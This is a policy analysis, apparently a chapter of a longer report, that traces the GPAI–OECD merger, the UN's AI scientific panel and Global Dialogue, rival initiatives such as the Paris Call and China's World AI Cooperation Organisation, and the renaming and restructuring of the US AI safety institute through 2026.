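A UN80 plan to merge two UN training institutions is less controversial, largely because few governments have strong views on who trains UN officials. Staff may well object, since the merger would cut their numbers by 26%. It would save up to $7 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026).

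In late September 2026 the larger merger was still a proposal. In its answer to UK Parliament's *UN Population Fund and UN Women* (2026), the British government said it remained open to the idea but had not seen enough evidence to justify it. The General Assembly must decide, and Guterres, the merger's main advocate, leaves office on 31 December. If his successor wins the Assembly's approval, EY expects combining the governing bodies, computer systems and supply chains to take more than four years.

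## The merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that works with outside experts on studies and practical tools for responsible AI. In July 2024, four years after its launch, it merged with the OECD's AI programme. GPAI's own documents record most of the steps.

### A climate panel for AI

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France held it in 2019. Their leaders, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, wanted an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) reports that every G7 member except the United States supported the plan at the 2019 Biarritz summit.

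The US joined the following year, both to influence the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the name changed from "panel" to "partnership". The US also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD's AI principles. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

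OECD staff ran the secretariat, but two national centres organised most of the substantive work. CEIMIA, a non-profit centre in Montreal, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, according to its *Activity Report* (2025). A centre at Inria, a French research institute, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. In December 2023 members chose Tokyo for a third centre, to work on generative AI. By March 2024 GPAI had 29 members and about 150 experts.

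### Mandate, money and control

GPAI's participants disagreed about what it was for. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the US and some large European governments insisted that officials would do that at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. These governments wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out policies. Brookings argues that this confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs. The OECD also had its own network of experts, ONE AI, which contributed to a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents. GPAI therefore competed for experts' time with the organisation that housed its secretariat.

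Figures from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, give a more favourable impression of GPAI's output. By March 2024 the centre had counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects, including its own as well as GPAI's, and classed 34 of the deliverables as applied. The figures don't show how many people used them, but Brookings doesn't measure usefulness either.

GPAI's founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff turnover. Governments do sometimes give money to another government's centre, although Brookings says they find this nearly impossible. CEIMIA, for example, obtained about C$5.4 million from the UK and C$1.5 million from Singapore. But that money was for particular projects, such as one on privacy-enhancing technologies, and a centre cannot easily use project money to keep permanent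 staff.

Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25–35 million in total. It does not explain how it reached this figure. GPAI's secretariat received much less from GPAI's members, who were each contributing €54,000 a year by 2024. If all 29 had paid in full, they would have raised about €1.6 million a year. Canada and France also paid for their own centres, so the comparison is rough.

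Canada and France also controlled those centres, so other members felt little ownership of the work. That probably made the funding problem worse, since a government has little reason to pay more for a body that two other governments run.

### From an expired agreement to a merger

The secretariat's place at the OECD depended on a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new one but failed. The table follows the merger from that point, based mainly on a concept note that GPAI approved in June 2024 (GPAI, 2024).

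| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The memorandum reaches its end date, and members support a six-month extension |
| January to May 2024 | A working group, initially of 18 members, meets five times |
| 7 March | The Executive Council considers two options and chooses a merger |
| 4 June | The Executive Council approves a proposal, but asks for clarifications about the expert centres |
| 26 June | The Executive Council approves the final text and sends it to ministers |
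| 28 June | Deadline for ministers to comment |
| 30 June | The extension runs out |
| 1 July | The merger takes effect |
| 3 July | Ministers announce it in New Delhi |

The other option in March was to keep GPAI's existing governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD. Members would have had less than four months to find a new host, staff and money. They chose instead to create a joint body with the OECD, on condition that it kept GPAI's name and identity, included a broad range of countries, served its members and gave experts a substantial role.

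Ministers approved the merger by written procedure, without having to meet and vote. They had two days to comment, and silence counted as approval, so the lack of objections is weak evidence of enthusiasm. However, officials had been discussing the plan for months, and Macron and Trudeau had met privately about GPAI at the G7 summit in June, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024).

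In December 2023 the ministers pledged to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, the New Delhi declaration that announced the merger repeated those words (GPAI, 2024). The promise was never credible, because GPAI had no secure budget and its secretariat was about to lose its host. The expiry date worked much like a sunset clause, forcing members to settle a question they had failed to settle in a year of talks. It probably also strengthened the OECD's position, since GPAI needed a host more urgently than the OECD needed GPAI.

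### The new structure

The merged partnership has three governing groups and a pool of experts, with one secretariat at the OECD.

| Part | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions, normally once a year |
| Plenary | All members | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members; meets at least twice a year |
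| Steering Group | Some members, the expert centres, chairs of expert groups, and representatives of business, unions and civil society | Prepares proposals, about once a month, but cannot take decisions |
| Expert community | Specialists whom members nominate or the secretariat invites | Gives advice and works on projects |

At its launch, the partnership brought together the 38 OECD countries and six others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The concept note promises all members "equal footing", with the same rights in every discussion and decision. It also promises arrangements to let citizens of non-OECD members apply for jobs in the secretariat. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a non-OECD member such as India can block a report or a new member, just as the US can.

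Members of the partnership are equal only within the OECD's rules, which govern its finances and procedures. Its budget is part of the OECD's budget. The six members from outside the OECD have an equal say in how the partnership plans to use its money, but the OECD, to which they don't belong, decides how much to provide.

India, the chair of GPAI, and Slovakia, the chair of the OECD's working party on AI, co-chaired the merged partnership for the rest of 2024. Serbia and Slovakia followed in 2025, and Singapore and Korea in 2026. Each pair has included one country from outside the OECD. The first Steering Group, which combined the leading groups of both bodies, was less balanced. Of its 16 government members, 14 came from the leadership of the OECD working party, and only India and Serbia were from outside the OECD.

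The merger also joined GPAI's experts with the OECD's network. The combined community has more than 500 members, according to the partnership's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The concept note sets no limit on how long they can serve.

The three expert centres stayed separate, with funding from their own governments. They can propose projects to the Plenary, and results that the Plenary approves carry the GPAI name. The centres can instead publish under an "affiliated" brand, in which case members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the partnership contributes no money. This option lets the centres pursue projects that more than 40 governments might never agree on, but the results do not have those governments' endorsement.

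Members that don't contribute to the OECD's core budget pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 before the merger. The concept note attributes the lower cost to replacing two overlapping secretariats with one. But six fees of €20,000 total €120,000, enough to pay for about one or two officials. Most of the cost has moved to the OECD's budget, so the cut in fees doesn't show how much the merger saved.

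### Meetings and members since the merger

The new Plenary first met in November 2024, and the Council met in Belgrade that December. GPAI (2024) confirmed in its Belgrade declaration that the partnership's official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The enlarged membership found it harder to agree on UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation. GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in July, but when someone suggested mentioning it again in December, GPAI (2025) recorded that members were "not fully aligned", and the final text left it out.

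Ministers promised in Belgrade to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia announced a GPAI summit there for 25–26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). A forum held in Bratislava that week included a high-level summit on AI, but Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a programme mainly about education and does not mention a GPAI Council. As of June 2026, the official list of *GPAI Declarations* had no entry after Belgrade. It is unclear whether the Slovak plan changed because members disagreed or for a more ordinary reason.

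The Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 14 months after its Belgrade meeting. The two chairs issued a summary in place of a declaration by all the ministers. In it, GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and reported that ministers had "underlined the success of the integrated partnership". Members of a body seldom criticise it in joint statements, so this is little evidence of how satisfied they were.

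By mid-2026 GPAI had 46 member countries plus the European Union, 18 more countries than in March 2024. Sixteen of the 18 were OECD countries that joined through the merger, and only Malta and Saudi Arabia applied. The merger was supposed to attract poorer countries, and an OECD official told Science|Business that Africa was a focus. But Malta and Saudi Arabia are both rich, and Senegal is still the only African member. A lower fee may not help much if poor countries find it harder to provide officials and experts than to pay.

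Applicants must also show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Members are probably not applying that condition very strictly, since they accepted Saudi Arabia, which failed to win a seat on the UN Human Rights Council in 2020.

GPAI membership has not stopped countries from joining rival bodies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, which was still a proposal a month earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil and Serbia among them, and Serbia had co-chaired GPAI the year before. In a regime complex, a government that wants influence in two overlapping bodies can sensibly join both. But the decision to join suggests that equal footing in GPAI did not give Brazil and Serbia everything they wanted.

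### Outputs and budget

According to the chairs' summary of February 2026, the partnership's main projects include data on computing capacity and AI investment, a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, studies of AI agents and of AI in agriculture, and improvements to the framework companies use to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct.

Several of these projects have produced results. In September, the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a study based on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI agents. By November, the policy toolkit was online and analysts had begun studying companies' submissions under a new version of the reporting framework, according to *Inside AI risk management*.

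It is hard to say how much of this the merger made possible. The OECD was already collecting AI policies and tools before July 2024. It published the study of AI agents in its own series, with itself as the author, and the study's catalogue entry lists GPAI only as a keyword. The OECD might well have published the same study even if GPAI had closed.

The expert centres have kept more of the old partnership's character. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, says in its *Rapport d'activités* (2025) that it now concentrates on "GPAI-associated" projects. One of its projects is Weave, an open platform with data from more than two million British homes that researchers can use to study electricity demand. CEIMIA counted 87 outputs since 2021, including 35 in the year to March 2025, roughly twice the average for earlier years. Some of that work must have started before the merger. In May 2025 the three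 centres brought more than 170 people to a workshop in Tokyo. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) announced another, to be held in Montreal a year after the first.

GPAI's public account lists the annual fee but no total budget, so outsiders cannot check whether the merger saved money. The one-off cost of merging was probably small by the standards of government mergers, because the OECD already employed both secretariats and did not have to align two sets of salaries or leave a building.

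### Rescue or absorption

Brookings expected the merger to rescue GPAI by giving it steadier money, a clearer purpose and a structure in which more members had a say. It made this prediction only two months after the merger, and the record since then partly supports it. The partnership has kept its members, attracted two more and passed the chair among countries that did not control the old centres. It has a steady host, though the missing Bratislava declaration suggests that regular meetings are still not guaranteed.

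Science|Business was less flattering, writing that GPAI had become "just another programme at the OECD", though one that gave outsiders a say. The OECD official it interviewed preferred to call the OECD "an institutional home". The Science|Business description is accurate on administration, because the OECD kept its staff, financial rules and procedures and brought GPAI under them. The merger was in effect an absorption, and OECD web pages now list GPAI among the organisation's own programmes.

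The merger reduced GPAI's independence, which was already limited because the OECD ran its secretariat and Canada and France directed most of its work. Countries outside the OECD lost some weight, falling from six of 29 members to six of 45, counting the European Union. In return, they gained a formal veto over the partnership's AI work at an organisation they do not belong to. For India or Brazil, that veto may be worth more than an equal place in a body with little money.

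GPAI's members could have afforded an independent body. At Brookings' figure of $5–7 million a year, 29 members paying equal shares would each have owed about $170,000 to $240,000, or three to four times the old contribution. The true cost might have been lower because the centres had their own funding. Members evidently did not value independence enough to pay for it, or did not trust each other to keep paying.

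Members may find the merger hard to undo. The concept note invites them to review their working methods regularly, but it sets no date for reconsidering the merger and no procedure for reversing it. A new secretariat would need its own staff, money and host, and the expert networks have already been combined for more than two years. The centres could leave most easily, because they still have their own staff and funding.

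A project that a country outside the OECD proposed, and that the OECD would not have started by itself, would be better evidence that GPAI has kept some independence. The 2026 list includes AI in agriculture, which is very important to India and Senegal, but it does not show who proposed it.

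## The United Nations' AI bodies: from a temporary advisory group to a panel and a dialogue

The Global Partnership on AI has fewer than fifty members, while the United Nations has 193. The UN began its own work on AI institutions in 2023 with a temporary group of advisers. In 2024, governments accepted in principle two of the group's ideas, a scientific panel and an annual meeting, and they set up both a year later.

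### The temporary advisory body

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts from governments, companies and universities to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. The group could only give advice, so he did not need a vote by member states.

The advisers first asked what an international system for AI would have to do, and left the choice of institutions until later. Their interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions, running roughly from the least to the most demanding:

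1. Assess where AI is heading and what effects it may have.
2. Keep the rules of different countries compatible.
3. Develop common standards for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Share talent, data and computing power.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate responses to emergencies.
7. Hold governments and companies to binding rules.

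The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed institutions mainly for the easier functions. It recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Until then, they preferred lighter arrangements that could use existing UN structures. This lowered the danger of locking in a badly designed agency. But the advisers did not define how serious the risks would have to become, so a government that opposes an agency can always say it is too early to create one.

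The advisory body ended once it had reported, so nobody had to campaign to close it, as Guterres later had to with UNAIDS. Its members also had no permanent posts to protect when they recommended what should come next.

### The Compact and the resolution

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisers published their final report. They could do this because negotiators had been discussing the main ideas for months. In the Compact, governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, but they only asked for options on how to pay for AI training and equipment in poorer countries. The UN also opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers much more than AI.

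The UN General Assembly settled the details in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The table shows the main terms.

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy | Discuss international cooperation and share lessons |
| Output | A summary report every year, and shorter thematic briefs | A summary of each meeting by its co-chairs |
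| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Selection | The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting |
| Length | Three-year terms | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |
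| Review | The Assembly may decide on its continuation at the review of the Compact, due in September 2027 | The same |

Neither body may deal with military AI. Because they have no end date, both can continue if the Assembly takes no decision in 2027. But the terms of all 40 panel members end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether they can serve again. The panel will then have no members unless the Assembly appoints some, which makes the appointments a kind of renewal vote. A long delay could leave the panel dormant without anyone abolishing it. Staggered terms would have reduced this risk and kept some experienced members on the panel.

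Funding is also uncertain, because staff must come from other UN work while the UN80 reforms are cutting posts. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions are publicly disclosed. An AI company could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of its products, a conflict of interest that disclosure would reveal but not remove.

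### Separating science from politics

Governments help choose the questions that the UN's climate panel studies, comment on its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. This gives them a reason to accept the findings, but each cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politically divisive. The AI panel has no comparable approval stage.

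The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments reached this arrangement. Its writer, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted governments to provide some guidance on the panel's administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He also describes wider agreement on keeping big technology companies at a distance.

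Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence. Its agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and Oweke writes that some lobby governments at each other's expense. Member states therefore declined to make the new digital office the panel's secretariat and asked for support from across the UN system. This stops any one agency from controlling the panel, but may leave it with several part-time helpers and nobody clearly responsible for its daily work.

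The main link between the two bodies is the panel's annual report, which it must present at the Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not have to respond to the findings, so the arrangement does more to protect the science than to ensure that anyone uses it.

Politics can still affect the choice of members. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the final list because of a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or employer, but does not limit the total number from industry. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology firms. These members may know things about advanced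 models that outside researchers cannot find out, but they also have a stake in how the panel describes the risks.

The resolution does not specify how the panel should write its rules of procedure, an omission Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. The omission lets the panel adjust its methods without reopening negotiations among 193 states. But if a government disputes a finding, the panel cannot point to a review procedure that governments approved beforehand.

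### The first year of work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports the panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse.

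The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so delegations had less than a week to read the report. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Participation was far broader than at any earlier forum on AI governance, but this left little time for each country to speak. A three-minute speech from every delegation would have taken more than eight hours in total.

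The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September in which they saw views starting to converge in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the first two, that AI holds promise but has wide-ranging effects, and that countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills. Few governments would dispute either point. Protecting children was another recurring theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which a new institution would have to settle.

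The second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) argues that the co-chairs should use the panel's work to guide these talks. The panel has started to publish thematic briefs, which could help if they arrive well before the meeting.

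By September 2027 the panel's members will be just over halfway through their terms and will probably have produced only one full annual report. The Assembly will be able to see whether the panel meets its deadlines and whether governments cite it, but it will hardly be able to tell whether the panel has improved any country's policy.

### How fast the UN moved

The preliminary report came out about ten months after the resolution and 21 months after the Compact. The table breaks down those 21 months.

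| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the terms of reference | 22 September 2024 to 26 August 2025 | 11 months |
| Choosing the members | 26 August 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 5.5 months |
| Arranging the first meeting | 12 February to 3 March 2026 | Less than 3 weeks |
| Writing the preliminary report | 3 March to 1 July 2026 | 4 months |

Negotiations and appointments took almost four fifths of the time. Future reports should come out faster because governments do not need to repeat these stages every year.

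AI changed a great deal over the same period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* estimated in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they doubled 2.8 times between the resolution and the preliminary report, becoming about seven times as long.

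This may be too high for the period. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, although METR used harder tasks for the later figure. At the slower rate, time horizons grew about fivefold while the UN was choosing the panel and waiting for its first report.

A yearly report is much better suited to this pace than the climate panel's six-year cycle, during which time horizons would double 20 times if the trend lasted that long. But the AI panel only reviews existing research. If the studies it uses are six months old at publication, and governments rely on the report for another year, some of the evidence will be 18 months old by the end of that year. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown 32-fold in those 18 months.

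Facts about which countries lack electricity or computing power change fairly slowly, but a statement about what the best models cannot do may be wrong within months. The panel could put findings about model limits in its thematic briefs, which it can publish at any time. Oweke notes that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny, so the panel would give up some reliability for speed.

### Guterres's call for a framework

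At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

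The next day he told the Security Council that governments must use the panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. Neither body can do this under its present mandate, because the panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot make rules, and neither has a right to inspect a company's models. Much of Guterres's speech was about weapons and nuclear command, which the resolution excludes from both bodies' remits.

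A year is very little time for the UN, where governments needed eleven months to agree on terms for a panel that has no authority over them. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. A short, voluntary framework might be ready for the September 2027 review, but an inspectorate with access to models would almost certainly take longer.

The table compares the proposal with three other arrangements, as they stood in early December 2026.

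| Arrangement | Participants | Form | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework | Potentially all 193 UN members | Undecided | Guterres called for it in November |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | Six countries, ten companies and four non-profit groups | Voluntary declaration | Signed on 9 November and open to others |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 founding members, by China's count | Treaty | China ratified it on 6 November |
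| Agreement among executives in the US | Company leaders whom President Trump brought together | Mainly self-regulation | Signed in September |

### A smaller group in Paris

People who prefer smaller groups argue that a few willing governments can agree faster and set higher standards than the UN's 193 members. The signers of the Paris Call included Canada, France and the Netherlands, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks.

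Signing the Paris Call does not imply opposition to the UN. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names a Security Council meeting on AI among the efforts it builds on, and states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

One clear advantage of the Call over a purely intergovernmental agreement is that companies signed it themselves. But in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. The signers promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

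Of the ten companies, only Cohere and Mistral have their headquarters in a country that signed. The other governments can still influence companies that want to sell in their countries, and three of the six belong to the EU, whose AI Act also applies to foreign providers. But breaching the Paris Call carries no penalty by itself. The Call would have more effect if its signers agreed on a test that a UN framework could later adopt, much as the OECD's AI principles spread to the G20.

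### China's organisation

China's World AI Cooperation Organisation started with 29 signatories in July 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), and the ministry said it was still working to make the organisation operational. The organisation plans to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

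Caixin Global (2026) describes the organisation as independent of the UN system, but China Daily reports that China says it supports the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

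These statements are compatible if the organisation mainly offers training and computing power, which the UN panel and Dialogue cannot provide. They would be harder to reconcile if it wrote safety standards that conflicted with a UN framework. The Chinese organisation could also outlast the UN bodies, even if more governments prefer the UN, because it is based on a treaty rather than an Assembly resolution.

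### American objections

No country asked for a vote on the August 2025 resolution. A month later Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the US asked for a vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the US and Paraguay. Newsday reports that America's European allies voted in favour.

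The objection is weak as a criticism of the panel itself, which can only summarise research, but stronger as a prediction of where the UN's work will lead. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the panel and the Dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance", according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*, and Guterres now wants to use them to build oversight. But only member states can give the two bodies more powers, and each state could still refuse to join a treaty.

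The US government accepts some forms of oversight. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump convened a group of leading executives in September 2026, and that they signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. A domestic arrangement can work faster than a UN negotiation and can more easily protect companies' secrets. But it gives other countries no say, and they would have to trust American companies and officials to tell them about a dangerous model.

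The US cannot veto a General Assembly resolution, so other states could adopt a framework without it. Inspectors would then have no right of access to laboratories in the US, where many of the most advanced models are built. Other governments could demand test results before allowing a model onto their markets, but this requirement would not cover models that a company kept for its own use.

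## Government AI institutes and councils: renamed, moved and closed

The UN's AI bodies have no right to examine companies' models, so most government testing happens in national institutes, which depend on the companies' cooperation. Other government bodies give advice or apply the law. The table groups some of the best-known ones by legal basis.

| Body | Legal basis | Start | Main changes by December 2026 |
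|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | Statute with an end date | 2018 | Ended on schedule in 2021 |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Statute | 2021 | Still exists in law |
| EU AI Office, AI Board, scientific panel and advisory forum | EU regulation | 2024 | New tasks for the AI Office in 2026 |
| US Homeland Security AI board | Executive order | 2024 | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
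| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | 2023 | New names in 2025 and 2026 |
| UK AI Council | Ministerial decision | 2019 | Ended in 2023 |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Ministerial decision | 2018 | Lost its board in 2023; new name in 2024 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Ministerial decision | 2023 | New name in 2025; lost its host department in 2026 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Joint statement | 2024 | New name in 2025 |

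### Three names for one American institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it put inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. The institute could not force a company to hand over a model, so in August 2024 it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly published tests of a model from each company.

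In January 2025 Donald Trump replaced Biden and revoked the order. Trump's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025) later called the order an attempt to "paralyze this industry". The institute survived because it rested on a Commerce Department decision, not on the order itself. Its director left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

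The centre's mandate changed along with its name. It became the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing, and its new tasks included looking for security risks in foreign models and opposing foreign rules that might burden American companies. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who nevertheless saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The testing did largely continue. In September 2025, for example, the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

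The centre's next change of name was unrelated to its work. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, exempted old rules, contracts and grants, and gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's existing web page about its AI work, carried the new term within a day.

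The centre's leadership, publications and reporting line all changed in 2026, but mostly before it got its latest name.

| | Around the new name of June 2025 | January to September 2026 | Since the new name of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | More emphasis on industry, security and foreign models | The National Security Agency gained a central role in deciding which models to test | No known change |
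| Budget | No known change | Up to $10 million for the fiscal year | Still $10 million a year |
| Leadership | First director had already left | One director fired within days; the next resigned after three months | Still an acting director |
| Publication | Continued | Stopped, reportedly on the administration's instructions | A partner company published a benchmark |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department, through NIST | Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre | Informal reporting to the White House |

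The centre's name changes don't show the most important year in its history. Changes in staff are harder to trace than changes of director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, mentions departures but gives no number.

### What changed in 2026

The centre got a new director in April 2026, but he lost the job within days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman also runs the rest of NIST.

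On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an order on testing the most advanced models. It directed officials to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The officials who design the scheme are to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre.

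Scholars of gradual institutional change would call this layering, because Trump left the centre's mandate alone and added a new process beside it. Choosing the NSA is defensible, since it knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does and can compare a model's abilities with secret information. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so the centre could still lead in other areas, such as chemical weapons. The centre also has a role in the new testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But the NSA, which publishes very little, now decides which models matter most.

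About a week after the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress started asking about the missing reports in August.

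Some public work continues through partners. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Others can use a benchmark to test models, but publishing one doesn't disclose what the government found when it tested a particular model.

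The administration has been just as secretive about the wider testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished it in August but did not release it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they later declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. Companies that take part presumably know the terms, but their customers and foreign governments cannot rely on a framework they have not seen.

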